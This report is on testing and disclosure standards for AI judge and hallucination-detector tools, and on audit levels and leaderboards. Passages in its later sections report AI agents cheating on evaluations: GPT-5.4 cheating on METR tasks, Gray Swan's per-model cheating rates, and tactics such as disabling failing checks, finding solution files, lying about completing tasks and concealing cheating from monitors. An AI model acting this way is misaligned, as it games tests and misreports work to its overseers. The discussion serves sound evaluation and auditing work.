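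If the tool returns a score as well as a flag, the shop can label more of the answers that only just passed, since many misses are likely to be there. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a model that finds paragraphs about wages in notes of a central bank's conversations with firms. Its developers sampled 60 paragraphs from each of ten bands of the model's score. Over 1,000 simulated repeats, their sensitivity estimates had a spread of 0.014, compared with 0.034 for ordinary random sampling. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that uneven sampling saves the most human work when a judge is much more reliable on some kinds of item than on others. The shop should still label some high-scoring answers, because a tool can miss a mistake and give the answer a high score.

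### Checks that need no labels

Four other checks need almost no human work, so the shop can run them before anyone starts labelling. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends this order, on the grounds that comparing a judge with people makes little sense until the judge has proved consistent.

| Check | Good result | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
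| Send the same answer five times | The verdict stays the same | Verdicts near the threshold are partly luck |
| Add polite filler to a bad answer | The answer still fails | The filler dilutes the average, or the judge rewards length |
| Swap the order of two answers in a comparison | The same answer wins | The judge favours a position |
| Change one fact in a good answer | The score falls | The tool does not check facts of that kind |

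An AI judge can give different verdicts when it scores the same item again. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 was the most consistent judge on one set of conversations, yet it gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. Average scores vary less, but they can still vary too much to rank models. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, used GPT-4o mini to score 200 items per task ten times. The remaining uncertainty was about as large as the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking.

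Getting the same result on repeated runs is weak evidence that a tool is accurate. Much of the variation between runs comes from temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness a model uses, and a vendor can turn it down. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that lowering the temperature hardly changed how harshly LLM judges marked essays, and describes the judges as "precise about scores that are wrong". On one of four sets of essays, the best judge came closer to the human scores than two trained human raters came to each other, but it did not on the other three.

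Adding filler to a bad answer used to improve its verdict because judges preferred longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no such preference in any of 21 judges, though they tested only one set of instructions. If filler makes a bad answer pass today, the tool is more likely averaging over sentences and counting "We are happy to help" as a supported statement. This check suits a tool that scores only faithfulness, since filler should change the verdict of a tool that also scores brevity.

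The shop should also try changes that affect only the layout, such as extra blank lines. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, a free test kit from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) found that such changes disrupted judges' verdicts more than rewording did on most of their benchmarks. Their samples were tiny, mostly ten items per benchmark, so the kit is more useful to a buyer than the results. Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) report a clearer case in *MAWILE*, a similar kit from Megagon Labs. The small model Gemma 3 4B reversed fewer than 1% of its verdicts when they repeated comparisons unchanged, but 14–16% after edits that should have made no difference.

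Reversing the order of the answers matters only for tools that compare two answers. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B picked one position about 69% of the time, even though it was the most repeatable judge they tested. If a tool's winner changes with the order, the buyer can run every comparison in both orders and count conflicting results as a tie.

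Inserting errors comes closest to testing what the shop cares about. An employee takes 50 answers that seem correct, changes one fact in each, such as "30 days" to "60 days", and counts how often the score fails to drop. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) uses this count to test judges of images and text. If the score drops for 45 of the 50 changed answers, the tool's true detection rate for such errors is probably between 79% and 96%, a much narrower range than the shop got from 277 labels.

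However, that rate may differ from the tool's sensitivity to the chatbot's own errors, because invented errors may be easier or harder to spot. In Hassell and colleagues' tests on school maths problems, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly judged at least 96% of the original answers but detected only 41% of the faults inserted by one model and 55% of those inserted by another. Some of the difference must come from the faults themselves. A person should therefore write or check each invented error. When Dev and colleagues had a model insert violations into 16 records of agents at work, a human reviewer had to correct 14 of them.

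A tool can pass all four checks and still be wrong, as Hassell and colleagues warn. The checks are more useful for rejecting a tool early. For example, a tool that misses 30 of 50 changed facts is probably not worth two employees' time.

### Comparison with a cheap baseline

The shop now knows roughly how good the tool is, but not whether the vendor deserves the credit. To find out, it can give the same 1,000 answers and passages to a general-purpose model with a short instruction:

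> Compare the answer with the source text. List every statement in the answer that the source text does not support. If there is at least one, finish with "bad". Otherwise, finish with "good".

Suppose this baseline flags 80 answers, 50 of which the product also flagged. The employees already know that 24 of those 50 are bad. They label the other 30, again without seeing any verdicts, and find five more bad ones. The baseline caught 29 bad answers with 80 flags, and the product caught 28 with 77. The shop may still want the product for its dashboard or technical support, but it has no reason to pay extra for better detection.

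The wording of the instruction can decide the result. In an experiment by Commey, adding generic rules to a small Qwen model's prompt cut its passes on a test of answers with citations from 26 out of 30 to 9. The model was answering questions, not judging answers, but a badly worded instruction could also make a baseline look bad and the product look good. The shop can try two or three versions on the practice answers and choose one before it looks at the real labels.

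Published comparisons suggest that a general model often competes well with specialist tools. In *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, Sardana (2025) compared five detectors on six sets of answers. GPT-4o mini with a short scoring prompt was among the two best on three of the sets, two about company finances and one that required counting and sorting. Prometheus, a specialist judge, beat it on explanations for beginners and on medical abstracts. The most consistent detector was a commercial product from Cleanlab, but the study's code is in Cleanlab's own repository, so that result needs confirmation. Cleanlab's product also ran on GPT-4o mini, so its lead came from the software around the model.

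Biskupski and Kleber also tested specialist judges on criteria of their own. On the whole, the judges adapted less well than a general model of similar size with a basic prompt, and the ShieldGemma models did about as well as random guessing. But *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) tested six general models without giving them examples and concluded that they were not good enough to build a reliable detector on. Both studies used models that are now old. Cheap general models have probably improved since then, whereas a specialist judge improves only if its maker retrains it.

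A crude baseline can also show that a test is too easy. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found that four of six widely used collections for testing hallucination detectors included the correct answer in the prompt. A program that only measured how similar two texts were got nearly perfect scores on them. If a vendor's detector scores very well on a public collection, the buyer should ask how well simple text matching does on it.

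### Building an evaluation instead of buying one

A shop that has labelled 277 answers and written a baseline has already done much of the work of building its own evaluation. For an early-stage application, Commey suggests a minimum of about 100 varied examples, explicit pass criteria, a record of the prompt and model versions, and a sample that people have checked. If the shop built its own tool, it would also know which model judges its answers, decide when to update it, and send its documents to one fewer company.

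Several writers think most companies should run their own evaluations. Liao (2025) argues in *Why eval startups fail* that independent evaluation companies struggle to find customers because a developer who understands an evaluation well enough to want it can usually run it. Arena's revenue and the price of Arize are evidence against the title, but Liao may still be right about skilled customers. Wang (2026) presents in-house evaluation as a competitive advantage in *Why serious AI builders are skipping third-party evals*. Wang is a co-founder of Kaon AI, an AI company, and so is describing a choice that builders like Kaon make.

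*Evals are a scam and we're being gaslit* goes further and argues that most AI teams need only logging, ordinary quality checks and good taste. Its author runs a start-up that raised venture capital to sell evaluations. The argument goes against that product, so it is hard to dismiss as marketing, but the evidence is a series of conversations with engineers. The shoe shop would not have learned from logs and taste that its detector misses about a quarter of the bad answers.

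Building a tool takes longer than it first appears. The software developer Willison has spent several years looking for an approach he likes and is now on his third attempt. A home-made judge also needs tuning. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a hallucination test for models that process audio, improved its judge's agreement with people in stages. Guidance written for each question helped the most and examples labelled by people helped further, but letting the judge search the web made little difference. The shop could write such guidance for its 50 most common questions, but someone would have to update it whenever the returns policy changed.

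The more serious objection is that a company testing its own chatbot has the same conflict of interest as a vendor, because the team that built the chatbot may not want to find its faults. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* argues that AI companies' own figures are rarely comparable and calls for outside auditors to do the measuring. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, presents internal and external testing as complementary and describes the benefits of outsiders' independence and range of expertise. Both are mainly about companies that develop powerful models and make public claims about them. A shop that wants to fix its own chatbot does not have to convince anyone else, and it can reduce the conflict by having customer-service staff do the labelling.

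If the baseline does about as well as the product, a company with one chatbot and a competent developer is probably better off building its own tool. A company with 20 applications and nobody to maintain the software has more reason to buy one. Either company should own the labelled answers, so it can use them to test any tool it considers later.

### Questions and contract terms

The buyer should ask some questions before the trial because the answers affect the test. These include how much source text the judge receives and what happens to text that is too long. The buyer should also ask whether the tool stores old results, since a cache would make the repeat check meaningless, and what the tool returns when the judge fails to reply. A tool that silently records a pass in that case will look more lenient when its servers are busy.

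Four contract terms would make the test possible and keep its results useful:

- **A trial on the buyer's own data.** About 1,500 requests cover the 1,000 answers and all the checks. The contract should forbid the vendor to train on them.
- **Notice of changes.** The vendor gives, say, 30 days' warning before it changes the judge, the instructions or the threshold, and keeps the old version running meanwhile so that the buyer can compare them.
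- **Export of raw verdicts.** The buyer can download the verdict on each statement, with any errors, as well as the final score.
- **The right to publish results.** The buyer may tell others how the tool did.

A vendor can only give notice of changes it knows about, so the contract term should also require the vendor to monitor its supplier's model and report any change it detects.

Raw verdicts let the buyer see where a score came from. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats three things as necessary for auditing a judge: whether the software could read the judge's reply, what it did if it could not, and the verdicts that led to the final one. Verdicts on single statements also show whether a tool flags an answer for the right reason. In Blue Guardrails' test of its rivals, three tools were right about more than half of the answers but reached an F1 of only 22–24%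 at identifying the false claims. If a tool flags the wrong sentence, an employee may check it, find no error and send the bad answer to the customer.

Vendors are likely to resist the right to publish more than any other request. Some technology companies already prohibit benchmarking in their terms, and a vendor can reasonably fear that a careless test will damage its reputation. The shop could offer to show the vendor its results two weeks before publishing them, and to publish any reply alongside them. Publication also helps when each buyer is waiting for another to pay for testing, because the next shoe shop could start from these results.

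A small company that signs up on a website cannot usually negotiate any of this. It can still pay by the month, save every verdict as it arrives and leave if the tool gets worse.

### Rare failures, later changes and other uses

A test on 1,000 answers can easily miss rare failures. If the chatbot wrongly promises a refund once in 10,000 answers, the batch has only about a 10% chance of containing an example. Finding no examples is also weaker evidence if the labellers can overlook them. By the rule of three, 60 clean records would rule out a failure rate above 5%, but Mohl and colleagues assumed that their graders would catch only 80% of violations, so they required 75. If a rare failure would be expensive, the shop can write 50 examples of it and see how many the tool flags. This would test whether the tool can recognise the failure, but wouldn't measure how often the chatbot makes it.

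The results also apply only to the tool as it was during the trial, so the shop can keep the labelled answers and resend them every month to detect changes.

A detector's error rates on one chatbot may not apply to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using error rates measured on one model's output to correct another model's scores without a specific justification. Suppose the shop replaces its chatbot with a more fluent one, whose mistakes are harder to spot. The true failure rate rises from 3% to 4%, while the detector's sensitivity falls from 75% to 50% and its specificity stays at 95%. The share of flagged answers would drop from 7.1% to 6.8%, so the dashboard would show a slight improvement even though the chatbot had become worse. The shop would need to label a fresh sample of the new chatbot's answers to detect the decline.

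## A minimum standard of disclosure for evaluation tools

When buyers test a detector on their own answers, they repeat earlier buyers' work unless one of those buyers published the results. Vendors could spare customers some of this work by publishing the same basic facts about every product. Governments, researchers and AI companies have proposed lists of what an evaluation should disclose, but they wrote them mostly for people who test AI models and said much less about companies that sell testing tools.

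### What the existing proposals require

The shortest list is in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's AI Safety Institute, part of the federal innovation department (ISED). Under its guidance, evaluators of every kind should at a minimum disclose the purpose of a test and the uses it applies to, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result (including statistical uncertainty), and any conflicts of interest. The guidance is unusually specific about judge models. Evaluators that use one should give its version and prompt, and explain how far people checked its verdicts.

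Canada also belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. The network completed its first guide, *Best Practice*, in July 2026. *Best Practice* recommends that outside evaluators running existing automated tests compare a judge's verdicts with human judgements on a representative sample, label each version of a test, and keep the logs of both the judge and the tested model. Much of this is record-keeping, and an evaluator could follow most of it without publishing the records.

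The network's guide builds on NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices from the US standards agency. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The network was still citing that draft in July. NIST wrote the draft mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems, but also sought comments from people who only read the results, such as procurement specialists.

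OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) lists six details that outside evaluators of the most advanced models should include in their reports. One of its examples shows why these details matter. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had cheated on some of the tasks it had apparently completed, and excluding those cut the estimate to about six hours. A reader who saw either number without the scoring rule would get the wrong impression.

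OpenAI has an interest in how other people test its models, and the six details it lists do not include funding or conflicts of interest. It also suggests its own open-source program, Codex CLI, as a common setup for comparing different companies' coding agents. That may favour OpenAI's models if its engineers have tuned them to work with the program.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) relies less on evaluators filling in forms. Its software gathers published results from existing databases, puts them in a common format and shows readers which details are missing. The AI Evaluator Forum also has a standard, AEF-1, for outside evaluations of AI systems.

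| Proposal | Main audience | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISED | All evaluators | Purpose, method, model and settings, limits and uncertainty, conflicts of interest |
| International Network, July 2026 | Outside evaluators running existing automated tests | Human checks on the judge, version labels, logs, settings, uncertainty |
| NIST, draft of January 2026 | Technical staff who evaluate AI systems | Choosing objectives and benchmarks, running tests, analysing and reporting results |
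| OpenAI, May 2026 | Outside evaluators of frontier models | The claim, the test's content, the system, the budget, the methods used to draw out its abilities, checks for distorted results |
| Reuel and colleagues, June 2026 | Researchers and policymakers who read published results | 28 fields on each benchmark, plus warnings about missing settings and conflicting scores; no field is compulsory |

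Published results fall far short of any of these lists. Reuel and colleagues used their software to check about 102,000 results for 5,816 models for the few settings needed to repeat each test, such as temperature and maximum answer length. At least one setting was missing in 96.5% of cases. When a developer and an outsider both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsider supplied 16.6% of these settings on average and the developer supplied none.

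These percentages describe what reached the databases, so a setting that a developer published only in a PDF could count as missing. Some models also do not let users choose a temperature. But the gaps have consequences. In 94 of 181 groups of results from more than one organisation, the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. The threshold ignores chance variation, so some of these differences may mean little, but readers cannot work out the cause of a difference without the settings. (Even this paper on careful reporting gives two totals for its results, 101,843 and 101,955, and two for its interviews, ten and 12.)

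A company that relies on a hosted tool may be unable to follow these proposals. Under ISED, the shoe shop would report its judge's version and prompt, but if it scores its chatbot with a hosted detector, it doesn't know either unless the vendor tells it. Without that information, the shop would have to leave the description of the judge blank, even if it tried to complete every item on the list.

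### Eight items for vendors

The following list is a synthesis of these proposals and the failures that earlier sections described. No standards body has adopted it.

| Item | What the vendor states | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What the tool measures | Its definition of a bad output, and whether it counts statements, answers or documents | A buyer assumes that a citation with a working link must support the claim |
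| 2. Scoring steps and threshold | What text the judge receives, how the tool splits answers, treats unclear cases and combines verdicts, and the pass mark | Two products give one answer 0.83 and 0, and both call the score "faithfulness" |
| 3. Judge | The model, its exact version and its supplier, or the fact that a fixed rule or a person decides | The judge favours its own model family without the buyer knowing |
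| 4. Validation data | Where the examples came from, how the vendor chose them, who labelled them and how often the labellers agreed | A vendor uses results on research abstracts to sell a detector for marketing copy |
| 5. Error rates | The numbers of hits, misses, false alarms and correct passes, with confidence intervals, the base rate and the number of versions tried | An accuracy of 95% hides a precision of 37%, or is the luckiest of ten results |
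| 6. Known failures | Length limits, weak languages and the types of error the tool often misses, with examples | The tool cuts a long source short and rejects true statements |
| 7. Change log | The date of each change to the judge, instructions or threshold, and of the last validation | A customer blames its chatbot for a fall in scores that a new judge caused |
| 8. Interests | Owners and funders, and any customers or investors with a stake in the systems the tool scores | A reader assumes that the company behind a ranking has nothing to gain from it |

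Items 4 and 5 are the most useful to a buyer and the most expensive for a vendor that has never tested its tool. The vendor should publish the four counts themselves so that a buyer can calculate sensitivity, specificity, precision and the base rate, and estimate the uncertainty in each. If the vendor labelled only a sample of the answers its tool did not flag, it should give the sample's size so buyers can weight the counts.

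A vendor can fit all this into a paragraph or two. For an invented detector, the public version might read:

> The detector flags an answer if the supplied source does not support every statement in it. A language model, which we rent from another company and identify to customers, checks each statement against the full source. Unclear cases count as unsupported. We tested version 3.2 in October 2026 on 1,000 answers drawn at random from four shops' chatbots. Two trained people labelled every answer without seeing the detector's verdicts. They agreed on 94%, and a third person settled the rest. The detector caught 51 of 60 bad answers (85%, interval 74–92%) and passed 893 of 940 good ones (95%, interval 93–96%). We compared three sets of instructions on other data and tested only the best one on these answers. The detector often misses errors in tables, and it rejects sources longer than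 50,000 characters. Our change log is public. The founders own the company, and no developer of language models has invested in it or buys from it.

The shoe shop can use this to estimate how the detector would perform on 1,000 of its own answers if 3% of them are bad. The detector would catch about 26 of the 30 bad answers and raise about 48 false alarms. At the worse end of both confidence intervals, it would catch about 22 and raise about 64 false alarms. Either result meets the shop's rule of catching at least half of the bad answers with no more than 100 flags, so the detector is worth a trial. The shop could not have made these estimates if the vendor had advertised only that its detector was "94% accurate" on the same test.

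Some items need adapting for other products. Arena's original ranking has no judge model or reference labels, so for items 3 and 4 Arena would describe who votes and how it chooses the battles. A certifier would name the exact version and configuration of the agent it examined. A certifier's error rate is harder to measure, but it could publish how many applicants failed and how many certified agents later had serious incidents.

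### What vendors can withhold, and from whom

ISED distinguishes three audiences for sensitive results: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer of the tested system, who may need a full account of the system's weaknesses to fix them. A commercial tool needs a slightly different division because its customers rely on its scores.

| Audience | What it sees | What the vendor may withhold |
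|---|---|---|
| The public | All eight items, with a few labelled examples | The judge's exact instructions, the code, most of the labelled examples and, for a private tool, the judge's name |
| A customer under a confidentiality agreement | The judge's name and version, where documents go, notice of changes and every verdict on the customer's own data | The instructions, the code, other customers' data and secret test questions |
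| A trusted outside checker | The instructions, all the labelled examples, the logs and the full list of customers and investors | Only material that has no bearing on the claim, such as personal details in customers' documents |

The vendor of a private detector can tell customers in confidence which model it uses as a judge. Readers of a public leaderboard sign no agreement with the vendor, so it can tell them which model graded the answers only by publishing the name.

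Vendors have the strongest case for keeping instructions and labelled examples secret, but a checker can verify both without publishing them. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 secret examples. The checker picks 100 at random, has its own expert relabel them, and reports that the expert disagreed with the vendor on four. The public would then know that the expert would probably disagree with between 2% and 10% of all the vendor's labels.

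Frontier AI companies already make arrangements of this kind for some safety claims. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes how its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves them considerable discretion. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests terms for such work, including confidentiality agreements, limits on taking copies off site, and rules for storing and deleting the evaluator's notes. It also warns that a company can undermine the assessment's independence if it has too much control over the evaluator's access and notes.

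An evaluation vendor could adopt the same terms on a smaller scale. The checker might read the judge's instructions on the vendor's premises without taking a copy. The checker should still be free to publish which version it examined, what it checked and what it found, so that the vendor can't hide unfavorable reports from the public.

### Grading the checker's work

"Independently verified" can mean anything from a few weeks of test requests to years of access to a company's staff and records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe the difference, designed for companies that build the most advanced models. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust.

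| Level | Typical work | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Tests through an API for weeks or a few months, some internal documents and a few interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, basic failures of safeguards | Deliberate concealment, gaps between documents and real practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work with partial access to the system's internals, logs and staff, including reruns of some of the company's own tests | Careless practice, cherry-picked results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
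| AAL-3, high | Years of continuous oversight with full access | Most concealment, changes that invalidate earlier findings | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks against active deception, with hardware attestation and surprise inspections | Even fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

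Brundage and colleagues suggest that every frontier developer begin with AAL-1 and that the leading ones aim to reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they considered the two highest levels not yet feasible. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess or certify AI systems, such as METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, and would benefit if more companies bought audits.

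No small vendor could pay these prices, and a hallucination detector does not need an audit of the whole company. But the principle that auditors should say what they took on trust applies equally to detectors. At the first level, a checker would send its own labelled answers through the ordinary API and take the vendor's word for which judge the detector uses. At the second, it would also rerun the vendor's validation, relabel a sample, read the instructions and confirm from the logs that customers get the version it tested. At the third, it would repeat these checks after every change. The fourth would rarely be worth the money for a low-stakes tool, such as one that checks answers about shoe returns.

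A first-level check reveals more about a detector than about a frontier model. An auditor testing whether a frontier model can help with a cyberattack may miss an ability that appears only with clever prompting, or that the model conceals. A detector's customers mostly want to know how it treats ordinary answers, which the checker can observe directly. The vendor could still cheat by recognising the checker's account and sending its requests to a better model or a human reader. The checker can make this harder by signing up as an ordinary customer.

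Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when important assumptions behind them no longer hold. The invented detector's sensitivity of 85% applies to version 3.2. When the judge changes, the vendor should mark the figure as out of date until it has run the new version on the 1,000 labelled answers. The rerun would take little work because the vendor can reuse the labels.

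### kluster.ai's hallucination leaderboard

kluster.ai ranks language models by how often they hallucinate. It publishes the prompts and settings it uses to obtain the models' answers, but it grades those answers with its own hallucination detector.

Most organisations in Reuel and colleagues' study did not publish their prompts and settings. An outsider who has these can ask the same models the same questions, but cannot independently check the grades without labelling the answers or using another judge. If the detector is wrong, running it again on the new answers will probably repeat its errors.

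Even a mediocre detector can rank models correctly if its error rates are the same for all of them. The ranking becomes unreliable when its error rates differ between models, perhaps because one model writes long explanations and another writes short sentences.

Suppose the detector catches 80% of bad answers from both of two models, but its specificity is 97% on model A and 99% on model B:

| | True hallucination rate | Hits | False alarms | Reported rate |
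|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4% | 3.2% | 2.9% | 6.1% |
| Model B | 6% | 4.8% | 0.9% | 5.7% |

Model B hallucinates 50% more often than model A but ranks above it. A difference of only two percentage points in the detector's specificity is enough to reverse the order, and an overall accuracy figure would not show this difference.

For this leaderboard, the most important part of item 5 is therefore separate error rates for several models with different writing styles. If two experts each spent five minutes on each of 300 answers from one model, the labeling would take 50 hours and cost about $6,000 at $120 an hour. kluster.ai could do this for three or four models instead of all of them. It could also grade every answer with a second judge from another company and publish both rankings. That would be much cheaper, but agreement between the rankings would be weaker evidence, because judges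 tend to make the same mistakes.

Item 8 also matters here because the leaderboard advertises the detector, which gives kluster.ai an interest in persuading readers that the detector is reliable. This gives it no obvious reason to favour one model over another, but it would have one if it earned money from some of the ranked models, for example by hosting them. Kluster.ai should disclose on the leaderboard whether it does.

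### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

The security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026 to publish the results of its own safety tests. The tracker reports how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

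The meaning of these figures depends first on how cheating is defined. The International Network gives several examples of how models exploit a test, such as searching online for the answers, disabling checks that fail, and finding solution files left on the computer. Lying about having finished a task might also count. To fix an agent, its developer needs to know which of these the agent did.

Gray Swan tested agents on 25 scenarios, which limits what readers can conclude from small differences between agents. If it ran every scenario equally often, each one accounts for 4% of an agent's runs. Claude Fable 5.2's 4.1% cheating rate could therefore come almost entirely from one scenario in which it nearly always cheats, or from occasional cheating in many. In the first case, its gap with GPT-6.2 Astra might disappear if Gray Swan replaced that scenario. Publishing each agent's rate in each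 scenario would show which explanation is right, whereas thousands of extra runs on the same scenarios would not.

The large differences are much more robust. Under the same assumption, Grok 4.7 must have cheated in at least 13 of the 25 scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in at least 16, so one or two odd scenarios cannot explain their results.

Readers also need the error rates of whatever method Gray Swan uses to identify cheating. If the method flagged only 0.8% of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs, the tracker's lowest result, it probably raises false alarms on no more than about 1% of that model's honest runs. False alarms could then explain the 50.9% of Grok 4.7's runs that were flagged only if they were far more common on Grok's runs.

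No similar argument limits the number of misses. An agent that hid its cheating well would get a low score, just like an honest one. To tell the two apart, Gray Swan could have people plant known examples of cheating, some carefully concealed, in records from several agents. It could then publish how many its method finds. It could still keep the scenarios secret, since developers might otherwise train on them.

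Zico Kolter, one of Gray Swan's founders, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, and an OpenAI model has the lowest cheating rate in the results. There is no sign in the figures that this connection affected them. Gray Swan should still disclose it beside the results, along with any developers on the list that pay the company for testing, so that readers don't learn of it elsewhere and wonder why it was left out.

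### Cost, box-ticking and gaming

Small vendors could reasonably object that a disclosure standard would favour their larger competitors. A one-person company can write down its scoring steps in an afternoon, but expert labels for 500 answers might cost over $10,000. Even then, if 3% of the answers were bad, the sample would contain only 15 bad ones. A detector that caught 13 of them would have a measured sensitivity of 87%, with a confidence interval from 62% to 96%. A large vendor could afford enough labels for a much narrower interval.

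The list requires vendors to report their uncertainty but doesn't set a maximum. A small vendor can publish a wide interval or write "not measured" under item 5, which takes no extra work and gives buyers a good reason to run their own test. ISED says that expectations should be proportionate to risk, so a free tool for developers could reasonably disclose less validation than a detector that hospitals use. The International Network considers it an open question what evaluators with few resources should do first. For a detector vendor, the first step is probably to label a small random sample of real answers before working on a longer document.

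Reuel and colleagues also point out that forms and checklists make different teams enter the same information repeatedly, and that organisations have often failed to adopt them. Their software avoids some of this work by taking information from existing databases. It can do less for a closed detector, whose error rates may exist only in the vendor's own files, if at all. But a vendor that publishes its eight items once, in a machine-readable format, would not have to answer the same questions for every customer.

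Box-ticking is a more serious danger, because a vendor can complete a form without revealing anything. Under "known failures", for example, it could write that the tool may occasionally make mistakes. The FactSheets that vendors gave to public agencies contained many vague answers like this. Brundage and colleagues worry that frontier audits could also turn into a "checkbox exercise", and propose a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that oversees auditors of public companies in the United States.

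Automatic measures of completeness have the same weakness. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that theirs shows whether a field has an entry, not whether the work behind it was rigorous. They avoid letter grades, pass marks and rankings by completeness, which gives vendors less reason to fill in fields just to raise their score. But the software still calculates a completeness score from 0 to 1, which a procurement office could easily turn into a pass mark.

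Asking for counts and examples makes empty answers easier to spot, but a dishonest vendor could still invent the numbers. A buyer can catch some false numbers by running a trial, and an outside checker can compare the numbers with the raw labels.

Vendors can also game a reporting template without lying. ISED warns that overly rigid approaches to reporting could encourage gaming, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists the flexibility of report templates among the open questions for evaluators. Suppose a template required every detector vendor to publish its sensitivity. A vendor could build its validation set from crude errors, such as a 30-day limit changed to 300 days, and truthfully report that its detector caught 95% of them. A competitor that tested on real mistakes might report 70%, even if its detector was better.

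The template should fix the four counts, so that buyers can compare them, and let vendors choose and explain their data. A looser template would not solve the problem, because each vendor could then choose its measure as well as its data. Vendors that use invented errors should report them separately from natural ones, so that a buyer can ignore the 95% if its own chatbot rarely makes such obvious mistakes.

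For the most important comparisons, an outside checker should choose the test answers after vendors have submitted the final versions of their detectors. Vendors could still tune their detectors to the type of text they expected, but they could no longer pick the examples that made their detectors look best.
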